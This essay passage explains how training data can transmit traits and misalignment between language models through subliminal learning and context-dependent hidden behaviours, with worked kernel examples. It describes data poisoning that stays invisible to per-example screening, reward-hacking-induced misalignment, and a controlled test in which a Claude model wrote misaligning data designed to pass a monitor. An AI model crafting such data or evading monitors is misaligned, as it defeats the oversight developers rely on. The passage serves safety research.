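Effects can even spread through data with no visible connection to the behavior. In work Anthropic published in 2025, Cloud and others made a "teacher" model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those lists also came to prefer owls. Misalignment can spread in the same way. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that it occurred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

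They proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher. To see why, suppose each model has a single output f, and f(t) measures its preference for owls on a prompt t. A small training step that raises f(t) in the teacher changes the teacher's weights by α∇f(t), where α is the step size. The teacher's output on a prompt z that asks for numbers then changes by about αK(z, t), where K is the tangent kernel at the shared starting weights.

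The student then trains to reproduce this change on z. With a learning rate of η, its weights move by ηαK(z, t)∇f(z). Its score on the owl prompt therefore changes by

ηαK(z, t) × K(t, z) = ηαK(z, t)²

Every number prompt either raises the student's score for owls or leaves it unchanged, whether the kernel is positive or negative. The kernel is a factor twice, first when the teacher's change toward owls alters its answers to number prompts, and again when training on those answers alters the student's score for owls. The effect is therefore proportional to the kernel's square, which cannot be negative.

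If the student starts from different weights, the two factors come from different kernels. Their product can then be negative, and contributions from different prompts tend to cancel. The table gives invented values for three number prompts.

| Prompt | Teacher's kernel with the owl prompt | Product if the student has the same kernel | Kernel of a different student | Product for the different student |
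|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.09 | −0.1 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| Total | | 0.14 | | −0.01 |

This is some of the best evidence for measuring similarity by gradients. The connection between the numbers and owls exists only for models with nearly the same weights. If the lists contained a hidden message about owls, other capable models should be able to learn from it too. The tangent kernel predicts this dependence on weights, which no measure based on the words or their meaning could do.

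However, the theorem guarantees only the direction of the movement, which may be too small to notice, and it covers only plain gradient descent. Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher instructed to answer only in German. Their students could learn to answer in German from lists of numbers when trained with AdamW, but never did with plain stochastic gradient descent. So similarity depends partly on the optimizer, as Guo and colleagues' formulas for Adam and RMSprop would suggest, and a tangent kernel that leaves out the optimizer may badly underestimate how far a trait spreads.

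Learned features could also explain the result. A preference for owls may shift activations that slightly affect which numbers the teacher writes, and a student with the same features would learn the shift. But the theorem doesn't require the shared weights to contain any recognizable feature, so it would also hold for two copies of a random network.

### Why examples are not independent votes

Judging a dataset by examining its examples separately can fail badly, even though Domingos's formula adds up one term per training example. Clarke and colleagues found training data that had little or no effect alone but gave a model a hidden behavior once they added clean data of a similar kind.

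In the main experiment, a German-speaking teacher model wrote number lists for a user named Michael. A student trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added ordinary lists for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no other prompts. Training longer on Michael's lists alone did not have this effect. The pattern also appeared in an image classifier and in models trained on examples of reward hacking. Those models became more misaligned only in the context that marked the examples.

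Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data provide a contrast. In the first set, the task and the name always occur together, so the data don't show which one goes with the behavior. The model learns to link the behavior mostly to the task, which is more prominent. The added data contain the same task without the behavior, so only the name reliably predicts the behavior.

A network with two weights and a fixed kernel behaves the same way. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. The input x₁ represents the task and is large, while x₂ represents the name. The table shows the weights gradient descent reaches and how strongly the network shows the behavior when only the name is present.

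| Training examples | Final weights | Output for the name alone, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) with desired output 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| (3, 0) with desired output 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (0, 1) | 1 |

The examples have effects of 0.1 and 0 separately, but an effect of 1 together. Even together, the clean example contributes nothing directly, because its similarity to (0, 1) is 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 0. Instead, it keeps the network from fitting the first example through the task, so the error on the first example lasts longer and that example's coefficient rises from 0.1 to 1.

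The prediction is still exactly a sum over examples, so Domingos's theorem is unaffected. But an example doesn't have a fixed influence, because its coefficient depends on the rest of the training data, even when the kernel never changes. So Clarke and colleagues' results don't favor the feature-learning view by themselves. An exemplar model can predict them too if it calculates all the coefficients together. The results are also consistent with the success of attribution methods that add up separate effects, since those methods were tested on removing only a small part of the data.

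Clarke and colleagues found that one language model could learn the behavior without any clean data if it had enough of the other examples. Their simple regression model does not predict this, and it also doesn't account for the choice of optimizer.

These results are a problem for developers who screen training data one example at a time. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found a related weakness in a controlled test at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to those the company uses. Claude succeeded when it could practice against the monitor and had enough attempts. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models, and such monitors are one of several defenses it uses. Because the data were designed to get past the monitor, the test doesn't show how often such data occur naturally.

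*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two kinds of training text that teach models the same false facts, but only one kind causes misalignment. Nobody had optimized the text to evade a screen, yet two automated screens flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any dataset and could not distinguish the harmful kind from the harmless one. A simple classifier that counts words separated the two kinds with 89.3% accuracy, but nothing in the wording indicated which kind to remove.

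A model may learn good behavior from its examples and then apply it where it is harmful. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) proposes that a model trained to share open-source code may also start sharing the private data of an app's users. Sharing open-source code is appropriate, so screening only the training examples would not reveal the problem.

The dependence between examples could also limit safety training. If refusals appear only in chats, while the same model earns rewards for misbehaving in coding tasks, training could tie good behavior to the chat format, just as it tied the small network's output to the name. This might partly explain why chat-based training failed to carry over to agentic tasks in Anthropic's reward hacking study, although the researchers did not test that explanation. It would also help explain why more varied safety training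 worked better, because the format no longer predicts good behavior once the training includes examples of it in both settings.
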